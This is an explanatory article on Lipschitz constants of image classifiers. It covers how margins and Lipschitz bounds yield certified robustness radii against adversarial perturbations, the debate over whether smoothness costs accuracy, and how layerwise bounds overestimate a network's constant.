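# Lipschitz constants of neural networks: can a classifier be smooth everywhere and still accurate?

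## What does a Lipschitz constant say about a classifier?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, any two inputs that lie 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart, anywhere in the input space. This matters for neural networks that classify images, because a tiny change to an image can change the network's answer. A network with a known, small Lipschitz constant comes with a proof that no change below a certain size will do so. But the network must also tell the classes apart, so its output has to change somewhere. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a network must lose to have such a proof, and about why it loses any.

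### Scores, margins and decision boundaries

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that much of the research uses as a test, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a score for each class from this list, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The continuous function F that maps the image to the scores is called the *score function*. Many networks then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities but keeps the classes in the same order, so the analysis can stop at the scores.

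The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Scores of 3.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "ship" give the prediction "cat" with a margin of 3.1 − 2.6 = 0.5. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal and the prediction changes.

A classifier's scores change gradually as the image changes, but its prediction jumps from one class to another. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier with more than one possible answer therefore cannot be Lipschitz in the strict sense. Researchers use "Lipschitz classifier" to mean a classifier with a Lipschitz score function.

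### Adversarial examples and two distances

Around 2013, two groups independently reported that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a trained classifier misclassify it. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed this for support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

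The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that meets three conditions. It lies within a stated distance of the original, a person would still put both in the same class, and the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong. In the book's example, a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a wombat after almost invisible noise is added. The condition about the person is needed because the network should change its answer if someone repaints the panda until the picture really shows a wombat.

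The distance between two images depends on how it is measured. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single number. Suppose all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image go up by one step on a scale of 0 to 255. The L∞ distance is then 1/255, or 0.004, and the L2 distance is about 0.22. Changing just one number by 55 steps gives about the same L2 distance, but the L∞ distance is then also about 0.22.

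A guarantee in L2 or L∞ distance becomes much weaker when converted to the other. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, trained a small network and guaranteed half of its predictions against L2 changes of up to 1.02. That converts to L∞ changes of only up to 0.036, because a small change to every pixel adds up to a large L2 distance. An earlier method, designed for L∞, had guaranteed more than 94% of examples against L∞ changes of 0.1 on the same network design. Neither result is better outright. Most work on Lipschitz constants for images uses L2.

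### The constant as the steepest slope

For the L2 distance, the Lipschitz constant of a score function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the bars stand for L2 length.

If the function has a single output, L is its steepest slope. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), L equals the largest length of the gradient, or the value that length approaches if it never reaches a maximum (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). This constant is large enough because the output never changes faster along the straight line from x to x′ than the steepest gradient allows. No smaller constant would do, because a tiny step along the gradient where it is longest changes the output by almost exactly the gradient's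 length times the length of the step. For example, the function 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere, which has length 5, so L = 5.

A classifier has one output per class, so its slopes form a matrix. The spectral norm of this matrix replaces the gradient's length. It is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

This L is a *global* constant, meaning that it covers the whole input space, including static noise and other images that nobody would submit. The *local* Lipschitz constant is the same quantity within a stated distance of one input. It cannot exceed the global constant, and it may be far smaller if the steep regions are elsewhere.

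### From a margin to a guarantee

A bound on L turns the margin into a radius within which the prediction cannot change. The derivation takes a few lines. Let y be the predicted class for an input x, and let j be any other class. Now add a change δ to the input. By the definition of L, the scores together move by a vector no longer than L‖δ‖. The worst that can happen to the lead of y over j is that the whole movement goes into these two scores, with y falling and j rising by the same amount. Two equal movements of size a make a vector of length a√2, so each of them can be at most L‖δ‖/√2. The lead shrinks by at most twice that, which is √2 · L‖δ‖. While this stays below the margin, y stays ahead of every other class. So the prediction cannot change within

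certified radius = margin / (L · √2).

For the earlier scores of 3.1 and 2.6, the margin is 0.5, so with L = 1 the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. In the worst case at that distance, the higher score falls by 0.25 and the lower one rises by 0.25, so both equal 2.85.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use 36/255 as their test radius because it is common in the literature. That is about 0.141, so a network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.141 × 1.414, or about 0.2, to pass. The cat above passes easily, but a correct prediction with a margin of 0.15 fails. The radius is small. It allows a change of 36 steps in one colour value, or of about two thirds of a step in all 3,072 values.

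The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin in the example to 5, but it also raises L to 10, so the radius stays at 0.35. A large margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues report that ResNet-56, an ordinary network, classified one CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least roughly 100. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that L is at most 1, certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which takes a margin of only 0.34.

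The √2 is specific to L2. In L∞, both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ at once, so the divisor is 2L, with L also measured in L∞. With two classes, the sign of a single score is enough to give the class, and the √2 disappears. Petersen and Zech show that a score of size s cannot change sign within a distance smaller than s/L.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes little extra computation, because it needs only the scores that the network already produces. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses Lipschitz-based certification in networks of one to two billion parameters. But the value used for L must be a true upper bound, since dividing by an underestimate gives a radius that is too large, which invalidates the certificate.

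The certified radius also depends on which upper limit is used. For a large network, nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant, only an upper bound. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, dividing the margin by this bound gives the smallest radius, the exact global constant would give a larger one, and the local constant a larger one still. The nearest adversarial example is at least as far away as any of these radii, so a network can be much more robust than its certified radius indicates.

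A local Lipschitz constant measured only within 0.1 of the input certifies nothing beyond 0.1, even when the quotient is 0.3. Measuring over a wider region can raise the constant and shrink the quotient. Petersen and Zech therefore take the smaller of the quotient and the region's radius, and choose the region that makes this number largest. They add that this may require too much computation to be practical.

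### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network with L = 1 labels an image of a cat "dog" with a margin of 0.5, then every image within a distance of 0.35 provably gets the label "dog" too. As Brau and colleagues remark, certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the prediction is made, and no current method comes close to that.

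Researchers therefore test on images whose true class they know, and count only the correct predictions. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Ideally, researchers would also report the true robust accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test inputs for which the network gives the right class at every point within ε. Prach and Lampert note that computing this is in general NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so researchers report two substitutes. *Certified robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network, that means the correct class leads by more than √2 · ε. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried.

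The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and empirical figures. Every input counted in the certified figure is proven robust, so the true figure is at least that high. The empirical figure leaves out only inputs that are misclassified or have a known adversarial example, so the true figure cannot exceed it. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, 60 of them with a sufficient certificate, and an attack succeeds on 10 of the 80. The certified robust accuracy is then 60% and the empirical robust accuracy is 70%. The other ten correctly classified images have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example, so the true value could be anywhere from 60% to 70%.

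On real networks this band can be narrow or very wide. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, against their certified networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points at a radius of 36/255, 9.6 at 72/255, 14.1 at 108/255 and 21.7 at 255/255. Certified accuracy is thus fairly close to the true robust accuracy at small radii, but may be far too low at a radius of 1.

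The gap between the accuracy a Lipschitz bound certifies and the accuracy measured under attack does not show which figure is a poor estimate of the network's robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar widening gap in networks that label every pixel of a photograph, and attributes it to both measurements. Its Lipschitz bounds are tight only for small changes, and attacks can make the worst case look better than it is. Because a better attack might succeed where one has failed, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports its results under attack as upper bounds.

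### Training for the certificate

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried to explain their discovery with Lipschitz constants. They treated the network as a chain of layers, bounded how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input, and found large bounds. These are consistent with the fragility they observed but don't prove it, because an upper bound can be large while the true constant is small. Such bounds were also of little use as guarantees. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, earlier certificates from global constants only covered changes smaller than one step of the usual pixel scale, even for small networks.

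Their own contribution in 2018 was to make the certificate a target of training. They choose a radius c and, during training, add √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original margin is large enough to certify the radius c. On their small network, the median certified radius was 1.02 with this method, compared with 0.012 under ordinary training.

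A larger test used a 16-layer network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy fell from 98.31% under ordinary training with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) to 96.38%. Under an attack that allowed L2 changes of 0.5, accuracy rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. This gain is empirical, measured against one attack with a single starting point per image. The proven robustness was much smaller, with a little more than half of the test images having a certified radius above 0.029, about a fifth of the 36/255 radius commonly used today. A modified version of the network raised the median certified radius above 0.08, but its clean accuracy dropped to 86%.

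Tsuzuku and colleagues also noted that if c becomes extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. It gives every image the same scores, so no perturbation can change them.

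## Can a classifier be flat everywhere and still tell classes apart?

A score function that is flat everywhere gives every input the same scores, so it cannot tell classes apart. How much slope it needs depends on how close together differently labelled inputs lie and how far apart their scores must be. Much of the disagreement about smooth classifiers arises because some researchers treat the scale of the scores as fixed and others treat it as free.

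### The slope that two labels require

Suppose a two-class classifier gives each image a single score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", and must score a particular cat image +m and a particular dog image −m. If the two images are a distance d apart, the score changes by 2m over that distance, so the Lipschitz constant L is at least 2m/d. The average slope along the straight line between the images is also 2m/d, so a differentiable score must have that slope somewhere on the line. With m = 1 and d = 0.5, the slope must be at least 4 at some point between the images.

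Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, worked this out for a whole training set, nine years before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. They required a score of at least +1 on every positive training input and at most −1 on every negative one, and looked for the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant. Let D be the smallest distance between two training inputs from different classes. No function can manage with a constant below 2/D, and this one needs no more:

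g(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative input − distance from x to the nearest positive input) / D.

At a positive training input, the first distance is at least D and the second is zero, so the score is at least 1. When x moves, each distance changes by at most the length of the step, so their difference changes by at most twice that length. The score is this difference divided by D, so it has Lipschitz constant 2/D.

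The sign of g is the label of the nearest training input, which is what a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts. Such a classifier is therefore among the smoothest that label the whole training set correctly, but it may still do poorly on new inputs. Von Luxburg and Bousquet warn that searching over all Lipschitz functions may overfit, and they recommend searching a smaller family.

The bound 2m/d rules out a small Lipschitz constant only if m is fixed. If scores of ±0.01 are as acceptable as scores of ±1, the minimum slope falls by a factor of 100.

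### The case for steep boundaries

In *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) fixed the scale and argued that a global Lipschitz constant is the wrong measure for a classifier because it limits the slope everywhere. A classifier should be smooth away from the class boundaries, but we can expect sharp transitions near them.

Their evidence comes from counting pairs of training images with different labels. They took a network's ideal output to be a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The one-hot vectors of two different classes are exactly 1 apart in L∞ distance, so a pair of differently labelled images at L∞ distance d rules out every constant below 1/d. For several image collections, they plotted the share of such pairs that rule out each constant, and concluded that the training error cannot fall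 to zero unless the constant is large, for instance "greater than 4".

The order of magnitude is right for CIFAR-10. In 2020, Yang and colleagues found that the smallest L∞ distance between two of its training images with different labels is 0.212, which gives a constant of about 4.7 (1/0.212). But only the closest pair requires a constant that large. Lassance and colleagues found that the share of pairs closer than 0.3 is negligible, so a constant of about 3.3 is compatible with nearly all of them.

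In this argument, "training error" means the gap between the network's outputs and the one-hot vectors, not the share of images that the network misclassifies. If the network outputs 0.51 and 0.49 for an image whose targets are 1 and 0, the gap is large even though the network classifies the image correctly.

In place of the global constant, they proposed a local one. A network F is α-robust with radius r around its training examples if

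‖F(x + ε) − F(x)‖ ≤ α · ‖ε‖

for every training example x and every change ε shorter than r. This compares nearby inputs only with the training example itself, not with each other. They illustrate the difference with two training points from different classes and a classifier that jumps from one answer to the other halfway between them. The jump has infinite slope, so no global Lipschitz constant exists. Yet around each training point the output does not change at all until the halfway mark, so the classifier is α-robust with α = 0 and a radius of half the distance. The same holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier on any training set, if r is half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples.

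They then compared published CIFAR-10 networks. One was a strictly constrained network, whose structure keeps its L2 constant small. Another was a Parseval network, in which a training penalty pushes each layer towards a small constant without enforcing it. A third was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from images altered to fool it. The table gives the share of test images each network misclassified, first on clean images and then averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

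| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 31.6% |
| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% |
| Laplacian | 13.2% | 31.3% |
| Strictly constrained | 20.9% | 28.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| Ordinary counterpart of the adversarially trained network | 5.0% | 24.4% |

The strictly constrained network's error rate on clean images was 9 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Lassance and colleagues blame the constraint, which they consider incompatible with the training data, but the comparison cannot establish that. They acknowledge that it is not completely fair, because the networks come from different papers with different designs and training settings, and the strictly constrained one lacks the residual connections (shortcuts around layers) of the others. Corrupting the images raised the strictly constrained network's error rate by 7.6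 points and the ordinary network's by 19.7, so the constrained network had the lower error rate on corrupted images.

Another gap in the explanation is that it counts incompatible pairs using L∞ distances, but the strict constraint is in L2. Two CIFAR-10 images that are 0.212 apart in L∞ can be anywhere from 0.212 to about 11.8 apart in L2. One-hot vectors for different classes are √2 apart in L2, so any two images at least √2 (about 1.41) apart are compatible with one-hot outputs and an L2 constant of 1. We can't tell from the L∞ count how many pairs are closer than that.

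### Laplacian networks

The Laplacian network in the table comes from an earlier attempt to control a network's behavior near class boundaries without limiting the slope everywhere. In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) started by observing that a network separates classes gradually, as each layer moves the images to new positions. If one layer pulls two classes far apart, it stretches the region between them, and small changes to an image in that region become large ones.

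Their remedy adds a term to the training loss. For each batch of images, they add up the similarities between all pairs from different classes, before and after a layer. The term penalises the change in this sum from one layer to the next. (The name comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that gives the sum when the images are treated as points in a network of similarities.) Pairs from the same class are left out of the sum, so the network can still bunch them together. Pairs from different classes may move apart or closer, but only a little per layer.

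On CIFAR-10, with ten training runs per method, the method slightly reduced clean accuracy but improved accuracy under Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks. Combining it with Parseval training gave the best results under both kinds of perturbation. The method was also the most robust of those compared when 40% of the neurons were randomly switched off, a test in which Parseval networks did worse than ordinary ones.

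None of this yields a certificate. The penalty applies only to training images, and it acts on a sum over many pairs, so a network can still stretch a few pairs a great deal as long as the total changes slowly. The benefits have been measured in experiments but not guaranteed, and in the later comparison on 15 corruptions they had shrunk to 0.3 percentage points.

### Dividing the scores by the constant

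In *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), Béthune, Boissin and colleagues reject the idea that a small Lipschitz constant restricts what a classifier can do. They were answering Huster, Chiang and Chadha, who had written in 2018 that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations", but their reply also applies to Lassance and colleagues.

A 1-Lipschitz function can have any decision boundary that an ordinary network can. If a network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a function g/L with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The division doesn't change which class has the highest score for any input, so the predictions, the decision boundary, the accuracy and the distance to the nearest adversarial example all stay the same.

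For a plain network that alternates matrices with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the argument holds even if every layer must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Dividing ReLU's input by a positive number divides its output by the same number. One can therefore divide each matrix by its spectral norm and rescale the constant terms to match. This divides the original scores by the product of all the norms, so the predictions again stay the same.

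Rescaling cannot improve a certificate, because it shrinks the margin and L by the same factor. If the ResNet-56 mentioned earlier were rescaled to a Lipschitz constant of 1, its margin on the example image would be at most about 0.1 and would still fall to zero within a distance of 0.07 from that image. The rescaled network would be 1-Lipschitz and as accurate as before, but it would have almost no certified robustness.

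Accuracy is always compatible with a small constant if the outputs can be rescaled freely, but rescaling an existing network does not show whether accuracy is compatible with large certificates. Béthune and colleagues therefore also prove an existence result that starts from the labels instead of a network. If every point in a bounded region of inputs has one of two labels, and the points with each label form a closed set, then there is a 1-Lipschitz function whose sign gives the right label on the whole region and whose slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere. Requiring closed sets in effect requires a gap between the two classes, however small. Any finite collection of images meets this condition, provided that no image appears under both labels.

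Researchers tested how well a network with a small Lipschitz constant can separate classes when there is no pattern to learn. They took CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and replaced all its labels with random ones. A network can get these labels right only by memorising the images one by one, so the task is a common test of how complicated a boundary a network can draw. Their network had only three layers, two of them orthogonal, and a computed Lipschitz bound of 1.002. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images.

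Its accuracy on new images was 1%, which is chance level, as it must be with random labels. The experiment therefore demonstrates capacity but does not show whether smooth networks learn real classes well. Two networks trained with different loss functions both fitted practically all the training labels, but they differed greatly in how much of their robustness was provable. At a radius of 36/255, 38.2% of the training images had a certificate with one loss function and 91% with the other.

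Béthune and colleagues adjusted the temperature, the factor that multiplies the scores before the loss is computed, and got 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. Its 11.8% error is practically the same as the 11.9% of the ordinary network in the comparison by Lassance and colleagues. The two networks differ in too many ways to compare fairly, but a small constant alone evidently does not force the error up to the 20.9% of the strictly constrained network.

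### The signed distance function

The existence proof uses the *signed distance function*. Its absolute value at an input is the distance from that input to the decision boundary, and its sign gives the class. An input 0.3 from the boundary on the "cat" side scores +0.3, and an input 0.2 away on the "dog" side scores −0.2.

To see that its constant is 1, take two inputs x and y. If they are on the same side, let w be the boundary point nearest to y. Going from x to y and then to w reaches the boundary, so x is at most ‖x − y‖ farther from the boundary than y is. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so their scores differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If x and y are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z. Their scores have opposite signs, so they differ by the sum of the two distances to the boundary, which is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

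*The Price of Robustness* (2026) contains a similar proof and calls the result classical. It states the result for any bounded, path-connected domain, but the step for two points on opposite sides of the boundary also needs the straight line between them to stay inside the domain. The box of all possible images meets this condition.

The signed distance function has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. Moving from an input x straight towards its nearest boundary point reduces the distance by exactly the length moved, so the score changes at the maximum rate of 1. The exceptions are inputs with two or more equally near boundary points, such as the centre of a circular boundary, and these take up no volume. The function is therefore not flat, and its steepness is the same near the boundary and far from it.

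This uniform slope gives the signed distance function the largest possible certificates. The absolute value of any 1-Lipschitz score is at most the distance to its decision boundary. For the signed distance function, the two are equal, so the certified radius is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Béthune and colleagues note that an attacker can find that example in one step, by moving against the gradient for a distance equal to the score. They suggest that this may make the model easier to interpret, and do not consider it a weakness.

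With more than two classes, the construction gives the predicted class a score equal to the distance to the boundary and every other class a score of zero. This function is still 1-Lipschitz. Its margin equals the distance, so the general formula, margin divided by √2, certifies only about 71% of the true radius. The formula falls short because it assumes that the difference between two class scores has a Lipschitz constant of √2, while for this function the constant is 1. A certificate that uses the actual constant recovers the whole distance.

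For photographs, nobody can write this function down. The ideal version would measure the distance to the boundary of the best possible classifier, and training is supposed to find that boundary. But the construction does show that a smooth score can have any boundary and certify the full distance to it. Béthune and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale by training a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance function of a Koch snowflake, a very jagged, almost fractal curve, in the plane.

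### Flat regions and a steep boundary on a line

In a one-dimensional example, the input 0 belongs to the negative class, the input 1 belongs to the positive class, and the boundary is at 1/2. Both inputs are 0.5 from the boundary, so no method can certify a radius larger than 0.5 for either. If the classifier uses a single score, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant, L.

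The score x − 1/2 has slope 1 everywhere. At the input 0 its value is −0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

A second score is −0.5 up to x = 0.45, rises with slope 10 to +0.5 at x = 0.55, and stays there. It matches the previous score in its values at 0 and 1, its boundary and all its predictions. It is flat near both inputs, and so smoother there, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, so it certifies a radius of only 0.5/10 = 0.05. Dividing this score by 10 lowers the constant to 1 but leaves the certified radius unchanged.

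| Score function | Size of the score at 0 | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flat, slope 10, flat | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The same, divided by 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The loss follows a simple rule. The size of the score at an input is the height that the function must climb or descend on the way to the boundary. Divided by the distance, it gives the average slope along that way. The share of the true distance that a global constant can certify is therefore

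average slope on the way to the boundary / steepest slope anywhere.

For the steep score, this share is 1/10. It reaches 100% only if the score changes at its maximum rate all the way from the input to the boundary, so any flat stretch between them lowers it. Flatness on the side of the input away from the boundary does not lower it, and the function of von Luxburg and Bousquet is flat there. On this line, the function equals 2x − 1 between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that interval.

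Flat regions joined by a steep boundary are therefore the worst case for a global certificate, and Lassance and colleagues expected a good classifier to have this shape. Training towards one-hot outputs encourages it, because the loss falls as outputs get closer to 0 or 1 at every training example, even those near the boundary. Of the networks they measured, the ordinary one had the outputs that changed most over short distances. They attributed this partly to its outputs being the closest to one-hot vectors. They estimated these changes by adding random noise to 100 training images, which can miss the steepest directions, so the largest changes may be greater than they measured.

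### Does a local constant do better?

Measuring locally raises the certified radius of the steep score at the input 0 from 0.05 to 0.45. The score is constant within that distance, so its local Lipschitz constant is zero and the prediction cannot change. The definition of Lassance and colleagues compares nearby inputs only with the input 0. For a radius of 0.5 it gives α = 1, which certifies the full 0.5. Their argument for local measurement is sound for a function that already has this shape.

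A classifier doesn't necessarily need this shape, and a global constant can certify as much as local ones on a finite set of inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proved this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose local constants certify a radius ε for every input in the set under a two-class score function. Then some other score function makes the same predictions on the set, and its global constant certifies the same radius for every input.

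The proof first shows that two inputs with different labels, both certified for radius ε, must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels. The proof then divides the input space into cells, one for each input in the set, with each cell containing the points closer to its own input than to any other. The walls between differently labelled cells form the decision boundary, and the score grows in proportion to the distance from those walls. Every input in the set is more than ε from the nearest such wall, and the score has the same slope everywhere, so the global Lipschitz constant certifies a radius greater than ε for each input.

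For the inputs 0 and 1 on the line, the construction puts the decision boundary at 1/2 and replaces the steep score with x − 1/2, up to a scale factor. The new score agrees with the old one on the chosen inputs, but in higher dimensions it may classify other inputs differently. Like the results of Béthune and colleagues, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Leino and colleagues note that such networks may be hard to obtain by training, and that the computed bound on the global constant may be too loose even when the constant itself is small enough.

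Their measurements suggest that training partly achieves the ideal construction, in which the local constant around every input equals the global one. In ordinary networks, the average local constant they found around test images was practically zero compared with the upper bound on the global constant. In networks they trained with the global bound as part of the objective, it was between 6% and 35% of the bound. The slopes in these networks were much more even, though still far from uniform, and looseness in the bound accounts for some of the remaining difference.

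No classifier with more than one answer can be certified at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues add an output that means "not certified", which their classifier gives in a strip along the boundary. They aim for that strip to contain no realistic images, so that the extra output doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Where the conflict is real

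A small constant limits a network when the scale of its outputs matters. Béthune and colleagues grant this for regression, where a network predicts a quantity. If two similar houses sell for very different prices, a network that must output those prices needs a steep slope between the houses, and dividing its outputs by L would make the prices wrong. The same is true of a classifier that must reproduce one-hot vectors, so the argument of Lassance and colleagues is correct in that case. A loss function that rewards large scores can also make scale matter during training, even though the final predictions do not depend on how large the scores are.

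Setting the constant too low for the scale of the task can reduce accuracy. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes networks that map images to points, with a penalty when two images' points are farther apart than a chosen constant of 0.032 allows. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 100 lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by 11 on CIFAR-10, and by 46 on Imagenette-160, which has larger photographs. As the constant goes to zero, such a network maps all images to the same point. The experiment held the constant fixed and varied only how strictly training enforced it, so its results don't separate the effect of smoothness from that of an unsuitable scale.

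The second kind of conflict depends on the distance between inputs, not on scale. By the midpoint argument, two inputs with different labels cannot both have certificates for a radius ε if they are 2ε or less apart. This holds for every certification method, including those based on local or global constants, because it follows from the definition of a certificate. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the separation of 0.212 allows L∞ radii of up to about 0.1.

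A network's design can also prevent it from representing the distance function. If the inputs between −1 and 1 on a line form one class and all others form the second, the signed distance function is |x| − 1, so the network must compute an absolute value. With ReLU, the obvious way is to compute x and −x, set whichever is negative to zero, and add the results. The matrix that produces x and −x and the matrix that adds the results each have a spectral norm of √2. If each layer may have a norm of at most 1, both matrices must be divided by √2, and the network computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

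The network can still put the boundary in the right place by subtracting 1/2 instead of 1. But the slope is then 1/2, while the layers only guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified distance is half the true distance to the boundary. Multiplying the scores by 2 would restore the slope but also double the guaranteed constant. According to Brau and colleagues, no stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can represent the absolute value with its full slope.

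Other designs can. GroupSort, a replacement for ReLU, sorts small groups of numbers by size instead of setting the negative ones to zero. Given x and −x, it returns −|x| and |x|. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2|x|, and dividing both matrices by √2 reduces this to exactly |x|. Cem Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, if the layers obey limits based on the L∞ norm. Brau and colleagues caution that this result does not carry over directly to the L2 norm, which most certificates use. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate all of these functions too.

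Both proofs cover networks with one output, which is enough for two classes. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no such proof for networks with several outputs. Béthune and colleagues also had no proof for the orthogonal networks used in their experiments, although they had not come across a function that these networks failed to approximate.

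## How is a network's constant bounded from its layers, and how loose is the bound?

A certificate is calculated by dividing the margin by L, but training does not supply a value for L. Bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results gives an upper bound with the least computation. For an ordinary deep network, this bound is usually so large that the certificates are useless. A better calculation helps if the bound overstates the true constant, but if the true constant is itself large, useful certificates require a different network.

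### The layerwise product bound

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Suppose the first layer has Lipschitz constant 3 and the second has constant 2. Two inputs that are 0.1 apart are at most 0.3 apart after the first layer and at most 0.6 apart after the second, so the two layers together have a constant of at most 6. The same reasoning works for any number of layers f₁ to fₙ:

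Lip(whole network) ≤ Lip(f₁) × Lip(f₂) × … × Lip(fₙ).

The *layerwise product bound* multiplies the constants of a network's layers to get an upper bound on the network's constant. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias vector. The bias cancels when you subtract one output from another, so the layer's constant is the spectral norm of W. ReLU has constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers farther apart. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer with constant c becomes a block with a constant of at most 1 + c.

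Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, has constant 1/4 and that softmax has constant 1/2, and they note that earlier papers had given 1 for each. The value 1 is still a valid bound, but using it for ten layers of sigmoids makes the product about a million times (4¹⁰) larger than necessary. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite constant. Brau and colleagues explain that attention multiplies functions of the input by each other, so its slope can grow without limit.

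### Finding a layer's spectral norm

The usual method for finding a spectral norm is *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value before rescaling, so v gradually turns toward the direction with the largest singular value. After each round, the length of Wv estimates the spectral norm.

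A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 2 has a spectral norm of 3. If v starts with two equal coordinates, the first estimate is 2.55, and the next three are 2.86, 2.97 and 2.99. The estimates approach 3 from below because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 to more than 3.

A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, is also a linear map, but its matrix is very large. If the layer takes in 64 channels of 32 by 32 values and outputs the same number, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

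The Fourier transform breaks this matrix into smaller ones. It rewrites each channel as a sum of waves, and a convolution never mixes waves of different frequencies, so at each of the 1,024 frequencies the layer multiplies the 64 channel values by a 64-by-64 matrix. With suitable scaling the transform preserves lengths, so the layer's spectral norm is the largest among those of the small matrices. Together they have 4.2 million entries, about a thousandth as many as the full matrix.

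This calculation is exact for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image. Many networks pad the image with zeros instead. For these, the same calculation on a slightly larger grid gives an upper bound, because adding zeros preserves the input's length and cropping the output cannot increase its length.

### Why the product overshoots

The product bound equals the true constant only if some small change to the input is stretched as much as possible by every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4.

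These errors multiply across layers. If each layer's bound is 1.5 times too large, the bound for 20 layers is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times too large. A certified radius of 0.35 would then shrink to about 0.0001.

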